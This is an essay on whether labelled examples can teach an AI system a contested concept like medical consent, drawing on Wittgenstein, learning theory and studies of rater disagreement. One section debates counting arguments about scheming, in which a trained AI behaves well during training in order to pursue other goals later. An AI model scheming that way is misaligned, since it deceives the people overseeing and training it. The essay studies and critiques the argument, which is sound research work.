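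The teacher might explain that the pupil should always write the next number but one. But the pupil could take this explanation in an unexpected way, and could do the same with any explanation of it. Section 201 of the book states this paradox. A rule could not determine any course of action, because every action would accord with the rule on some interpretation and conflict with it on another. There would then be no such thing as accord or conflict.

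The regress also arises when people write guidelines for labellers. The hospital's guidelines forbid pressure. After an argument, somebody adds that pressure includes exploiting a patient's vulnerabilities. The team must then decide whether the system exploits a vulnerability when it chooses a warm tone because the patient lives alone. They can write a guideline about vulnerabilities, but they will then have to decide how to apply the words in that guideline too.

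The same section then calls the paradox a misunderstanding. Wittgenstein reserves "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another. He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show it when they obey the rule or go against it in actual cases. A walker who comes to a signpost normally reacts to it as she was trained to, without choosing among theories of what the arrow means. She counts as following it only because there is a custom of using signposts.

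John McDowell and Barry Stroud have developed this reply. McDowell argues that the sceptic wrongly assumes that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpretation before it can fit some actions and not others. Without that assumption, the regress never starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that the extensionality condition still raises a question, since someone who grasps the rule directly must have grasped plus and not quus. McDowell and Stroud would say that no explanation in more basic terms is available or needed. Boghossian and Crispin Wright doubt that this leaves a clear account of how a rule guides anyone.

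This reply describes ordinary labelling more convincingly than the others do. A labeller who reads that a patient was threatened by her brother marks "no consent" at once, without choosing a theory of pressure. But labellers can do this because people have an established way of treating threats. There isn't one for tailored disclosures, so the labellers have to stop and interpret the word "consent".

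Wittgenstein says that when he teaches a word through examples and practice to someone who lacks the concept, "I do not communicate less to him than I know myself." An objector suggests that the pupil has to guess the essential thing, which the teacher has kept back. Wittgenstein answers that he gives the pupil every explanation he can give to himself. If he is right, the designer need not have in mind a rule that settles every possible case and that the labels only partly reveal.

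This is encouraging for specification by examples, but Wittgenstein's teacher does much more than provide labelled cases. He has the pupil continue patterns and influences him through expressions of agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. The teaching also depends on the pupil's natural reactions. Wittgenstein compares the pupil who writes 1004 to someone who reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. Most people look in the direction the finger points without being taught to. In the terms used earlier, teacher and pupil need a similar inductive bias.

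### Hidden answers and missing answers

Labellers can be unsure about a case because they lack information. If the file does not record whether the patient's brother threatened her, there is still an answer, and the team can ask her for it. But if people's use of "pressure" leaves open whether the tailored disclosure counts as pressure, the team could learn everything about the patient and still not find an answer.

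Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined checking that there is a cat next door, then watching the animal grow to a gigantic size or come back from the dead. Nothing in the past use of "cat" determines whether the animal is an extraordinary cat or a new species.

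Blackburn illustrates open texture with the word "mother". The word caused little trouble while the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once technology allowed different women to do these things, he says, it became fruitless to ask which was the real mother. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which people can remedy with a more precise rule, such as calling a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. Open texture has no such remedy because nobody can write rules for every situation that might arise.

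Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture can become visible when an assumption that speakers took for granted turns out to be false. People who talked about consent could assume that whoever explained a procedure knew little about the patient and had limited time to plan what to say. The hospital's new system makes that assumption false.

There might be an answer that nobody has discovered yet. Waismann imagined a substance that passes every test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Hilary Putnam and Kripke argued that words like "gold" refer to natural kinds whose real nature science can discover. If they are right, there may have been an answer all along about whether the strange substance is gold. Perhaps pressure also has a nature that psychologists could discover. In response to the general argument, Shapiro and Roberts say that science is only one of the purposes for which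 people classify things. A psychologist might measure how far the tailored text changed the patient's decision, but the team would still have to decide how much influence is compatible with consent.

Waismann's account makes hidden and missing answers easy to confuse. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises him for not satisfactorily distinguishing semantic points, about what words mean, from epistemic points, about what people can know. In the cat example, he begins by asking whether an observer can be certain that there is a cat next door and ends by asking whether the creature would be a cat at all. Only the second question bears on open texture. The labelling team can separate the two kinds of question by imagining that they know every fact about the patient, the text and the system that wrote it. If they still disagree, the answer may be missing, or it may lie in some part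 of established use that they have overlooked, such as how people judge a salesman who studies a lonely customer before he calls.

Yudkowsky describes a case where the examples certainly lack the answer. He imagines showing an AI system pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. These would not teach it whether switching off Terri Schiavo's life support was murder. Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage, and doctors removed her feeding tube in 2005 after a long legal dispute between her husband and her parents. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that divided people over Schiavo would not affect how anyone labeled the pictures. Even a perfect learner therefore could not recover those considerations from the labels.

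There may still have been an answer. Yudkowsky thinks that people have to work out such cases through moral argument, and that their conclusions depend on their values. An ancient Greek labeller's values might have supported one verdict after enough reflection, even though the labels did not reveal it. But reflection might instead have led to different verdicts depending on which considerations came up first. If so, the labeller's original concept did not contain an answer, and a system could not be wrong about what the labeller had meant.

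If the answer is hidden, the designer may be able to find it by collecting more labels or talking longer with the labellers, but if there is no answer, whoever labels the case is making a decision. Shapiro and Roberts write that a community can decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". The hospital might create a separate category for agreement to a tailored disclosure and require a neutral explanation before the procedure goes ahead. A system that extended the old labels would settle the matter for the hospital, possibly without anyone noticing.

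### Can shared training align an AI system?

Some philosophers have proposed that Wittgenstein's account can guide AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They argue that people follow rules in similar ways because they have similar training, psychology and culture, and that definitions and lists of exceptions cannot replace this background. They recommend showing a system how people carry out instructions in many contexts, or telling it only whether its own attempts were satisfactory. They also recommend including information about the trainers' psychology and culture in the data, and suggest that developers could build separate systems for people with different backgrounds.

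The regress of interpretations supports the first part of this argument, since a longer list of explanations would only give the system more to interpret. The remedy is weaker because it consists mostly of more labelled examples. Information about the trainers adds features to each case, but many rules will still fit. The system can't learn what nurses think of tailored disclosures from the fact that a labeller is a nurse if no nurse has yet seen one. Wittgenstein's pupil also had the normal training and still wrote 1004. Training leads people to agree because they already react in similar ways, so a developer who relies on it assumes that the system reacts as people do.

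Feedback is more promising if it continues after the system is in use. The hospital's system could send unfamiliar disclosures to the labelling team, learn from their verdicts, and learn again when they change their minds. It would then be more like a speaker whom other people correct than a model trained on a fixed set of examples. This depends on the system recognising when a disclosure is unfamiliar, which a later section discusses, and on people noticing its mistakes.

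The philosophers who make this proposal concede that no training method fully settles how a rule applies in an unforeseen context. They hope that a system trained on people's psychological, social and cultural differences will adjust to new contexts more like people do. That would help where people with similar training tend to adjust in the same way, but the five labellers have similar training and still split three to two on the tailored disclosure.

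## How much can examples settle without prior assumptions?

The labellers who disagreed about the tailored disclosure may never have had a settled concept for the system to learn. But if the designer means exactly rule A and every label is correct, we can calculate how far twelve labels narrow the choice of rule, and what a learner must assume to narrow it further.

### Counting the concepts

Here, a concept is a list of verdicts, one for each possible case. The 64 possible cases therefore allow 2^64 concepts, about 18 quintillion. Each label halves the number that still fit, so the designer's twelve labels leave 2^52, or about 4.5 quadrillion. Exactly half of these count any given unlabelled case as consent, because each concept can be paired with another that differs only in that case. Counting the remaining concepts therefore gives no reason to prefer either verdict for a new patient.

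Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, argued that a learner without bias cannot go beyond its data. If a learner considers every concept and rejects only those that conflict with a label, it can repeat the labels but has no basis for classifying anything else. To generalise, it has to exclude some concepts in advance or prefer some to others, and the examples can't justify that choice.

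Describing the cases in more detail makes the problem worse. Yudkowsky points out in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* that forty yes/no features allow more than a trillion cases, and that the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to that number. A learner that ruled none of them out in advance would need to see every case. He concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", since the bias rules out far more concepts than the evidence does.

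The usual remedy is to restrict the hypothesis space, the set of rules the learner can consider. The designer might allow only conjunctions, which require some features to be present and others to be absent, and ignore the rest. With three options for each of six features, there are 3^6 = 729 conjunctions, including rules A and B. Only 17 fit the twelve labels. One is rule A, and the other sixteen all require a record, either alone (rule B) or with some or all of rule A's four conditions.

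This learner can generalise with confidence to 20 of the 52 unlabelled cases, because the 17 rules agree about them. But these are only the remaining cases that could arise at the first hospital, where records always match the other four features. The rules disagree about the other 32 cases, where the records do not match.

Restricting the hypothesis space can also exclude the intended concept. If the designer had wanted to accept either a spoken yes or a written record as agreement, no conjunction would have matched. An early paper, *Limitations on Inductive Learning*, argues that every learner faces some version of this problem. It tested three learning methods, including an early way of training neural networks, on the 256 concepts that can be defined over three yes/no features. All three performed very poorly across even this small set. The paper also uses a counting argument to prove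 an upper limit on how many concepts a learner can reliably learn.

### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a more general result, usually called the no-free-lunch theorem. If all possible concepts get equal weight, every learner has the same average accuracy on cases outside its training set.

The hospital example shows why. Whatever a learner predicts for the 52 unlabelled cases, each prediction is right under half of the 2^52 remaining concepts, so the learner averages 26 correct answers across those concepts. This holds for a learner that follows rule A, one that follows rule B, and one that gives the opposite of rule A's verdict in every new case. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains that he counts only errors on new cases because a learner's ability to reproduce its training set is usually of no interest and could make the results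 misleading.

The theorem depends heavily on the equal weights. Choosing a concept at random from the full list amounts to tossing a fair coin for each case, and past tosses carry no information about the next one. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) accepts that learning is impossible in such a setting and concludes that the only chance for learning is to exclude such artificial cases. Equal weights are unrealistic for a concept like consent, because people did not decide at random which of the 64 cases count as consent.

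Wolpert has defended the equal weights against the objection that the world is regular and some concepts are therefore more probable than others. He shows that, of the many ways to assign those probabilities, as many favour one learner as favour its rival. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) replies that he needs a reason for using any such distribution at all, and that averaging equally over distributions only repeats the assumption of equal weights at a higher level. This reply seems right. The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumption about which concepts are likely, but not that all such assumptions are equally good.

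### A guarantee for more cases of the same kind

Learning theory also has positive results. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, recommends to philosophers a theorem that comes from Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. It assumes that the correct rule belongs to a finite hypothesis space H. It also assumes that the examples are independent random draws from some distribution of cases, and that the cases on which people later use the rule come from the same distribution. The designer chooses an error rate ε to tolerate and a probability δ of ending up with a worse rule than that. It is then enough to have m examples, where

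m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

and |H| is the number of rules in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most ε.

The proof starts with a single rule whose error rate is above ε. This rule fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is less than |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

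Suppose the designer will tolerate a 5 per cent error rate and a 5 per cent risk of exceeding that rate, so that ε and δ are both 0.05. For the 729 conjunctions, the formula gives (6.59 + 3.00) / 0.05, which rounds up to 192 examples. For all 2^64 concepts, it gives 948. The second hypothesis space is about 25 quadrillion times larger but requires only about five times as many examples, because m grows only with the logarithm of |H|.

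However, 948 is far more than the 64 possible cases, so the sample must contain many repeats. A learner that considers all 2^64 concepts still has no basis for classifying the cases it has not seen. The guarantee holds because the cases still unseen after 948 random draws are probably rare, so errors on them add little to the total error rate. Mitchell's conclusion therefore still holds. A learner restricted to the 729 conjunctions needs fewer examples because it can rule out errors on cases it has not seen.

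The designer has only twelve labels, far fewer than either figure. The designer also picked the cases by hand, so the theorem does not apply to them. Even if the cases had been drawn at random, we could conclude from the formula only that a conjunction fitting all twelve is probably wrong no more than 80 per cent of the time.

Collecting 192 random examples would not help the designer choose between rules A and B. The two rules always agree at the first hospital, so rule B's error rate there is zero and it satisfies the guarantee for any ε. If records fail to match the other four features in 30 per cent of cases at the second hospital, rule B will be wrong 30 per cent of the time there. The formula has no term for how much the new hospital differs from the old one.

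If clerical errors had caused records to mismatch in just 2 per cent of cases at the first hospital, a random sample of 192 would have had about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one mismatch. A single correct label on such a case would have eliminated rule B.

The theorem assumes that old and new cases come from the same distribution, which Aaronson calls its "most serious drawback". The assumption suits a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not an Einstein who predicts phenomena unlike any yet observed. Aaronson discusses two other limits. The formula covers only finite hypothesis spaces, though a later theorem extends it to many infinite ones by replacing |H| with the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. The original theorem also gives no method for finding a rule that fits, and for some hypothesis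 spaces an efficient method would break widely used encryption.

### Preferring simple rules

A learner can also favor some rules without ruling any out. A simplicity prior does this by giving shorter rules higher probabilities before the learner sees any examples. In the most general version, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, the probability of a computer program falls exponentially with its length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule h, written K_L(h), is the length of the shortest program in language L that produces h. The prior probability of h is roughly proportional to 2^(−K_L(h)).

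A crude version of this prior works for the 729 conjunctions. A rule can require each feature to be present or absent, which makes twelve possible conditions, and four bits are enough to name any of them. Rule B takes 4 bits and rule A takes 16, so the prior makes rule B 2^12 = 4,096 times as probable as rule A. Both rules predict every label correctly, so the labels do not change this ratio.

The ratio depends on the code. Four bits allow sixteen code words, and the conditions use only twelve. If the designer assigned a spare word to "said yes, knew the facts, was free of pressure and was competent", rule A would take 4 bits too and the preference for rule B would disappear. But only someone who already had the concept of consent would have a reason to do that.

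Aaronson offers a partial answer to this dependence on language, which is familiar from grue. For any two general-purpose programming languages P and Q, there is a constant c such that

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c

for every x. The constant is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A speaker of the grue language can define "green" once and use the definition from then on, so the cost stays fixed however large the theory becomes. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", meaning that the choice of vocabulary matters less and less as learning problems grow. He doesn't claim to have solved the riddle. He thinks that grue goes "against the grain of the world", and that no purely linguistic analysis will explain why.

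This is reassuring for someone who wants to know roughly how complex a large theory is, but less so for the designer, who has six features and two rules that differ by only 12 bits. A bigger system could have the same problem. Two versions of a large theory of medical ethics might differ only in how they treat unrecorded agreement, and the choice of language could still determine which is shorter.

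### Separating values from errors

So far the system has had too few labels, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a problem that remains even when a system can predict everything a person would do. Suppose the hospital's system can predict a nurse's verdict in all 64 cases. In two of them, she accepts the agreement of a patient who was under pressure. Her concept of consent may allow for some pressure, or she may have been tired and made a mistake. A system meant to act on her values must distinguish between these explanations.

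Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which specifies how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function are compatible with her actual behaviour π when p(R) = π, and very different pairs meet this condition.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the nurse |
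|---|---|---|
| Her real mixture of skill and bias | Values correct verdicts | She wants to be right and sometimes fails |
| Behaves as she does whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wanted every mistake |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She fails at everything she attempts |
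| Her real planner, applied to the opposite of the reward it is given | Values incorrect verdicts | She wants to be wrong and usually fails |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a simplicity prior does not exclude the last four pairs in the table. Any compatible pair contains enough information to work out the nurse's behaviour, so the simplest pair can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The second, third and fourth pairs add only a few instructions to such a description, so they are all close to the minimum complexity. The last pair adds two minus signs to the first, so the two are almost equally complex, and simplicity cannot distinguish the nurse's values from their exact opposite.

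The proof applies to "reasonable" programming languages, in which these few operations can be written briefly. Someone could invent a language with a one-symbol name for the correct pair, but only if they already knew which pair was correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a simplicity prior would actively favour wrong answers. To separate bias from preference, a system would need to know, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about what was rational when they hear an argument. This makes it plausible that the correct pair contains a lot of information that the behaviour does not. Even if the conjecture is false,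 the proved result means that we can't expect simplicity alone to identify the nurse's values.

People do judge one another's values and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. A designer could try to give a system some of these assumptions. For example, the system could assume that the nurse's verdicts are more likely to be mistaken after a long shift than when she is rested. But the designer would have to supply this assumption about people along with the labels.

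### Does a count predict what a network will learn?

Counting the possible rules may show very little about which one a trained system learns. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make this objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), responding to an argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. That argument holds that training will probably produce a schemer, because many possible goals would lead a system to scheme and few would lead it to be honest.

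Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. In their example, researchers trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of functions that get all 992 training problems right is therefore 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992), which has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. If training picked one at random, the network would have no realistic chance of learning to add, but it did well on new problems.

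Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on other data, so an inability to represent such functions can't explain why networks generalise. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks to fail in this way, and these networks were almost perfect on the training set and no better than chance on new cases. Ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5 per cent of new cases right, even though there were bad networks close by.

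They argue that both arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. The results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. The May 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. For an equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle, the probability that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one chooses the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre along a radius, or its midpoint uniformly at random.

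How one counts the rules that fit the twelve labels also greatly changes the results for the second hospital's two patients, the woman whose consent nobody wrote down and the man who signed a form he could not follow.

| Way of counting | Share that says the first patient consented | Share that says the second patient consented |
|---|---|---|
| All 2^52 concepts, equally weighted | 50% | 50% |
| The 17 conjunctions, equally weighted | 6% | 47% |
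| The 17 conjunctions, weighted by the four-bit code | 0.02% | 94% |

The designer would need to know how training selects among rules before using any of these figures to predict what a particular network will do. The last row shows that a strong bias can make a learner confident and wrong about both patients.

Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defend counting the settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of counting functions. Many settings can produce the same function, and a simple function has far more of them than a complex one does because it leaves many parameters free to vary. Someone who counts settings would therefore expect networks to generalise, so the addition example is not an objection to this method.

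Research on random networks supports this. Mingard and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), studied networks that learn functions of yes/no inputs, much like the designer's table. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), they chose the parameters at random and found a bias towards functions with short descriptions, and this bias did not depend much on how they made the random choice. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) adds that a function's probability can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. Making the networks more chaotic weakens the bias, and they generalise worse.

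Researchers disagree about what sort of simplicity this is. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the common practice of keeping a network's parameters small already acts as a strong prior for short programs. Belrose, commenting on this kind of bias, would be "shocked if it has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity". *Solomonoff induction* accepts that the networks have a bias but says there is little use in treating it as a stand-in for Solomonoff's universal prior. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the report on scheming that Belrose and Pope criticise, complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how training selects for it.

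The explanation of why the bias helps also has a gap. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the classical theorems prove that the simplicity of a whole hypothesis space, as in the formula with |H|, leads to good generalisation, while the newer accounts concern the simplicity of individual networks and have no such proof. The paper also mentions evidence that the bias of a standard type of network is close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for data in tables, such as the designer's twelve cases.

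Belrose and Pope go beyond their argument about counting and claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalising "the way humans want", since it would otherwise have no economic value. Most of their evidence comes from tests on new cases of the same kind as the training data, and rule B would score perfectly on such a test at the first hospital. They also cite work by John Miller and colleagues in which performance on the training data predicted performance on test sets that looked fairly different. This is better evidence, but it concerns overall accuracy. If the second hospital failed to record just one agreement in a hundred and its records were otherwise reliable, a system that followed rule B would be right about 99 per cent of the agreements but would misclassify every patient whose agreement was unrecorded.

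## Do the people who label harm and consent share one concept?

The calculations about the twelve cases assumed that every label expressed the designer's own concept. In practice, developers collect labels from many people, who often disagree about the same case. Some disagreements come from mistakes that a second opinion would correct. In others, the labellers correctly apply different concepts, and somebody has to decide whose labels the system should learn.

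### How far safety raters disagree

Most labelling projects ask only three to five people about each conversation, which is too few to show how opinion divides. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation by answering 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political controversy and endorsements. One "yes" was enough for the reply to count as unsafe in that rater's overall verdict.

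The researchers removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, which left 36,400 verdicts. Just over 60 per cent were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure". These totals don't show whether raters agreed about individual replies, and often they did not. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an agreement score of 0.24 for this dataset, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. Ratings of toxic comments in another dataset scored 0.27, and ratings of politeness 0.44.

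Google's in-house safety experts, who write guidelines for raters, also labelled the 350 conversations. They disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34 per cent of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30 per cent of the conversations, and the reverse was true in 4 per cent. A developer who used the crowd's labels would therefore train a more permissive system than one who used the experts'.

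It is less clear which people disagree with which. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* found that demographic information did little to predict the DICES ratings, although age strongly predicted ratings of toxic comments. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that culture matters even in safety datasets not designed to provoke cultural disagreement. But it also cites earlier findings that a rater's moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than demographic groups do. *Just a strange pic* (2025), on the safety of AI-generated images, draws on research showing that raters bring personal and social reasoning to the task. A developer who recruits equal numbers of each age group and ethnicity may still miss the differences that best predict how people label.

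### Error, ambiguity and difference in concept

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why raters disagree. A rater may misunderstand the task or do it badly, the instructions may leave room for interpretation, or raters may have different views about what is harmful. Errors call for better training and checking, ambiguity calls for clearer instructions, and different concepts of harm call for a discussion about whose views to include.

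To tell these apart, they fitted a short set of rules to each DICES rater's labels. Each rule lists features that together make a reply unsafe, such as a false claim by the user and a chatbot that changes the subject. They then compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels.

Some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues class this as an error, because the task was to judge the reply. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting the user, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so Oesterling and colleagues class these disagreements as ambiguity.

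Labels also differed between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education labelled this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

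The labels alone cannot show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that many combinations of preferences and mistakes fit the same behaviour. A rater who condemns a polite reply to a racist message may have misread the instructions or may think that politeness towards racists is harmful. Oesterling and colleagues can call it an error only because they know what the instructions were. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to distinguish sincere beliefs from careless work and poor task design. For example, they removed raters who gave every conversation the same label, which could have excluded someone who sincerely found every reply acceptable.

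Ambiguous wording and differences in concept also overlap. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that asks for replies to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, and anyone who makes it more precise has to choose between rival ideas of freedom and equality. The hospital's labelling team faced the same kind of choice with the tailored disclosure, because their guidelines on pressure did not settle the case.

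### What a majority vote discards

Developers usually resolve disagreement among raters by majority vote. A reply that 51 of 100 raters consider safe gets the same label as one that all 100 consider safe, so the system learns nothing about the 49 who objected or their reasons. Oesterling and colleagues compared each demographic group's rules with rules fitted to the overall majority. Most groups had rules that identified replies the group considered unsafe but the majority did not. The vote reflected minority groups' views least, because the largest group in each demographic category had more influence on it.

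One proposal is to add the minority groups' rules to the majority's, so that the combined model flags whatever any group considers harmful. This would protect people whose objections the majority overlooks. However, the added rules can only make a verdict stricter, and a minority may also need protection from labels that are too strict.

Maarten Sap and colleagues found that labels for offensive language penalised African American English. A rater who doesn't know the dialect may mistake a friendly remark for an insult, and if most raters make this mistake, the majority label will be wrong. Adding more rules about what counts as offensive would make things worse for speakers of the dialect.

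Later work has tried to correct the bias and to find out who should do the labelling. According to Aroyo and colleagues, Matan Halevy and colleagues studied how bias against African American English passes from labels into hate speech detectors, and reduced its effects by adding a classifier specialised in the dialect. Nitesh Goyal and colleagues found that African American and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from raters in neither group.

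*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which concerns slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed, warns that letting members of the affected group decide the labels is too simple. People within one group have different attitudes to the same word, so a single "in-group" label would replace one majority's view with another's.

### What lay people count as consent

Legal theorists largely agree that deception invalidates consent. In their view, a patient who agrees to an operation because the surgeon lied about it has not validly consented, since she could not judge whether the operation fitted her values. The law is less consistent. For example, only seven American states treat any fraud as invalidating consent to sex, according to *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020).

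Sommers asked Americans to judge short stories in which one person will agree to something only on a certain condition, and another person lies about whether it is met. In one story, Marvin is considering elective ankle surgery but would refuse if he had to pay for it himself. His doctor knows that insurance will not cover the operation but tells him it will, and Marvin agrees. Participants rated how much he had consented from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). About two thirds gave a rating above 50, and 35 per cent gave 100. The table shows average ratings for this and other stories from her experiments.

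| What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Police lie about what they are looking for, and a man lets them search his home | 82 |
| A man lies about being married, and a woman agrees to sleep with him | 77 |
| A seller lies about termites, and a couple agree to buy the house | 73 |
| A researcher lies about the purpose of a study, and someone agrees to take part | 73 |
| A doctor lies about insurance cover, and a patient agrees to ankle surgery | 67 |
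| A man threatens to reveal a woman's secret, and she sleeps with him | 31 |
| A patient refuses bunion surgery, and the surgeon performs it anyway | 8 |

The participants rated the married man's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness but still thought that the woman he lied to had consented.

Participants in Sommers's experiments seem to have applied a moral standard for consent on which threats and incapacity matter more than lies. To test whether they took "consent" to mean only that someone had said yes, Sommers compared a story about blackmail with a similar story about a lie. The person said yes in both stories, and an earlier group had judged the two acts about equally wrong, but participants gave the blackmail story a much lower consent rating. In a further experiment, participants also gave lower ratings when a woman agreed to sex while very drunk.

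The results are weaker for the bunion surgery. When the surgeon lied about insurance cover to get the patient's agreement, the average rating was 42, well above the 8 for a flat refusal but below the midpoint. Participants also thought that he deserved less punishment than a surgeon who ignored a refusal. But Sommers also asked participants to decide, as jurors, whether the surgeon had committed battery, defined as intentionally touching someone without authorisation. 60 per cent said that the lying surgeon had, and 69 per cent said the same of the one who ignored a refusal, a difference that was not statistically significant. A labelling team might therefore get different labels by asking whether a patient "authorised" an operation and whether she "consented" to it.

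The participants were also more divided than the average of 42 suggests. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 43, close to the largest possible for that average (about 49), so many must have answered near one end of the scale or the other. This looks more like two groups with different views than one group that was unsure.

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, examined another part of the legal standard. Participants were less likely to accept consent as valid if the person lacked the capacity to make autonomous decisions, but no less likely if the person had that capacity and failed to use it. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers conclude that lay people have a general concept of valid consent that depends on having the capacity for autonomy, not on using it. On this view, a competent patient who signs a form without thinking may have consented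 as fully as one who reads it carefully.

Lay people think some lies defeat consent. Sommers's explanation is that these lies concern the essence of the act, rather than something incidental, such as the price. This might give the designer a more precise rule to teach, but someone would first have to say what is essential. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) points out that the explanation is circular unless researchers can measure essence without relying on judgements about consent.

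A hospital that replaced its labellers with a language model could get a distorted version of the lay concept of consent, and it would still face disagreement between models. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, ran versions of these experiments on several models, using a separate session for each version of a story so that a model could not adjust its answer to one after seeing another. Like Sommers's participants, the models judged that lies about the essence of a transaction damaged consent more than other lies that mattered to the person's decision. They were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much, exaggerating some effects and understating others. Oesterling and colleagues asked five language models to label chatbot replies about drugs and weapons, and each pair of models disagreed on between 10 and 20 per cent of them.

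### Which disagreements more labels can settle

Collecting more labels for each case helps most when the labellers' errors are independent. If each labeller misjudges one case in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority of five labellers will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. More labels don't correct a mistake that the labellers share, as they may when none of them knows the dialect in a text. The developer then needs different labellers or better instructions.

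Collecting more labels does not resolve ambiguity. If a case description omits an important fact or the instructions are unclear, disagreement among labellers can alert the designer to the gap, but additional labellers can only guess at what is missing. More labels also cannot settle whether a word applies to a case when its past use leaves that open, as it may for the tailored disclosure.

When labellers have different concepts, collecting more labels can hide the problem. In Sommers's experiment, 66 per cent of participants gave Marvin's agreement a rating above 50. Suppose the same share of the people whom the hospital might recruit would count it as consent. A majority vote of five labellers chosen at random would return "consent" about 78 per cent of the time, and a vote of 101 would return it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The larger vote is a much more reliable measure of what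 most people think, but if the designer means rule A, it is also more likely to give the wrong label.

The same thing can happen to the twelve cases. In cases 4 and 8, a competent patient said yes under no pressure but did not know the material facts. Suppose that in both cases the doctor had lied about the cost, and that most labellers regard this as compatible with consent. Both labels change from "no consent" to "consent", and the other ten stay the same. Of the 729 conjunctions that the learner can consider, only one now fits:

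consent = said yes, free of pressure and competent.

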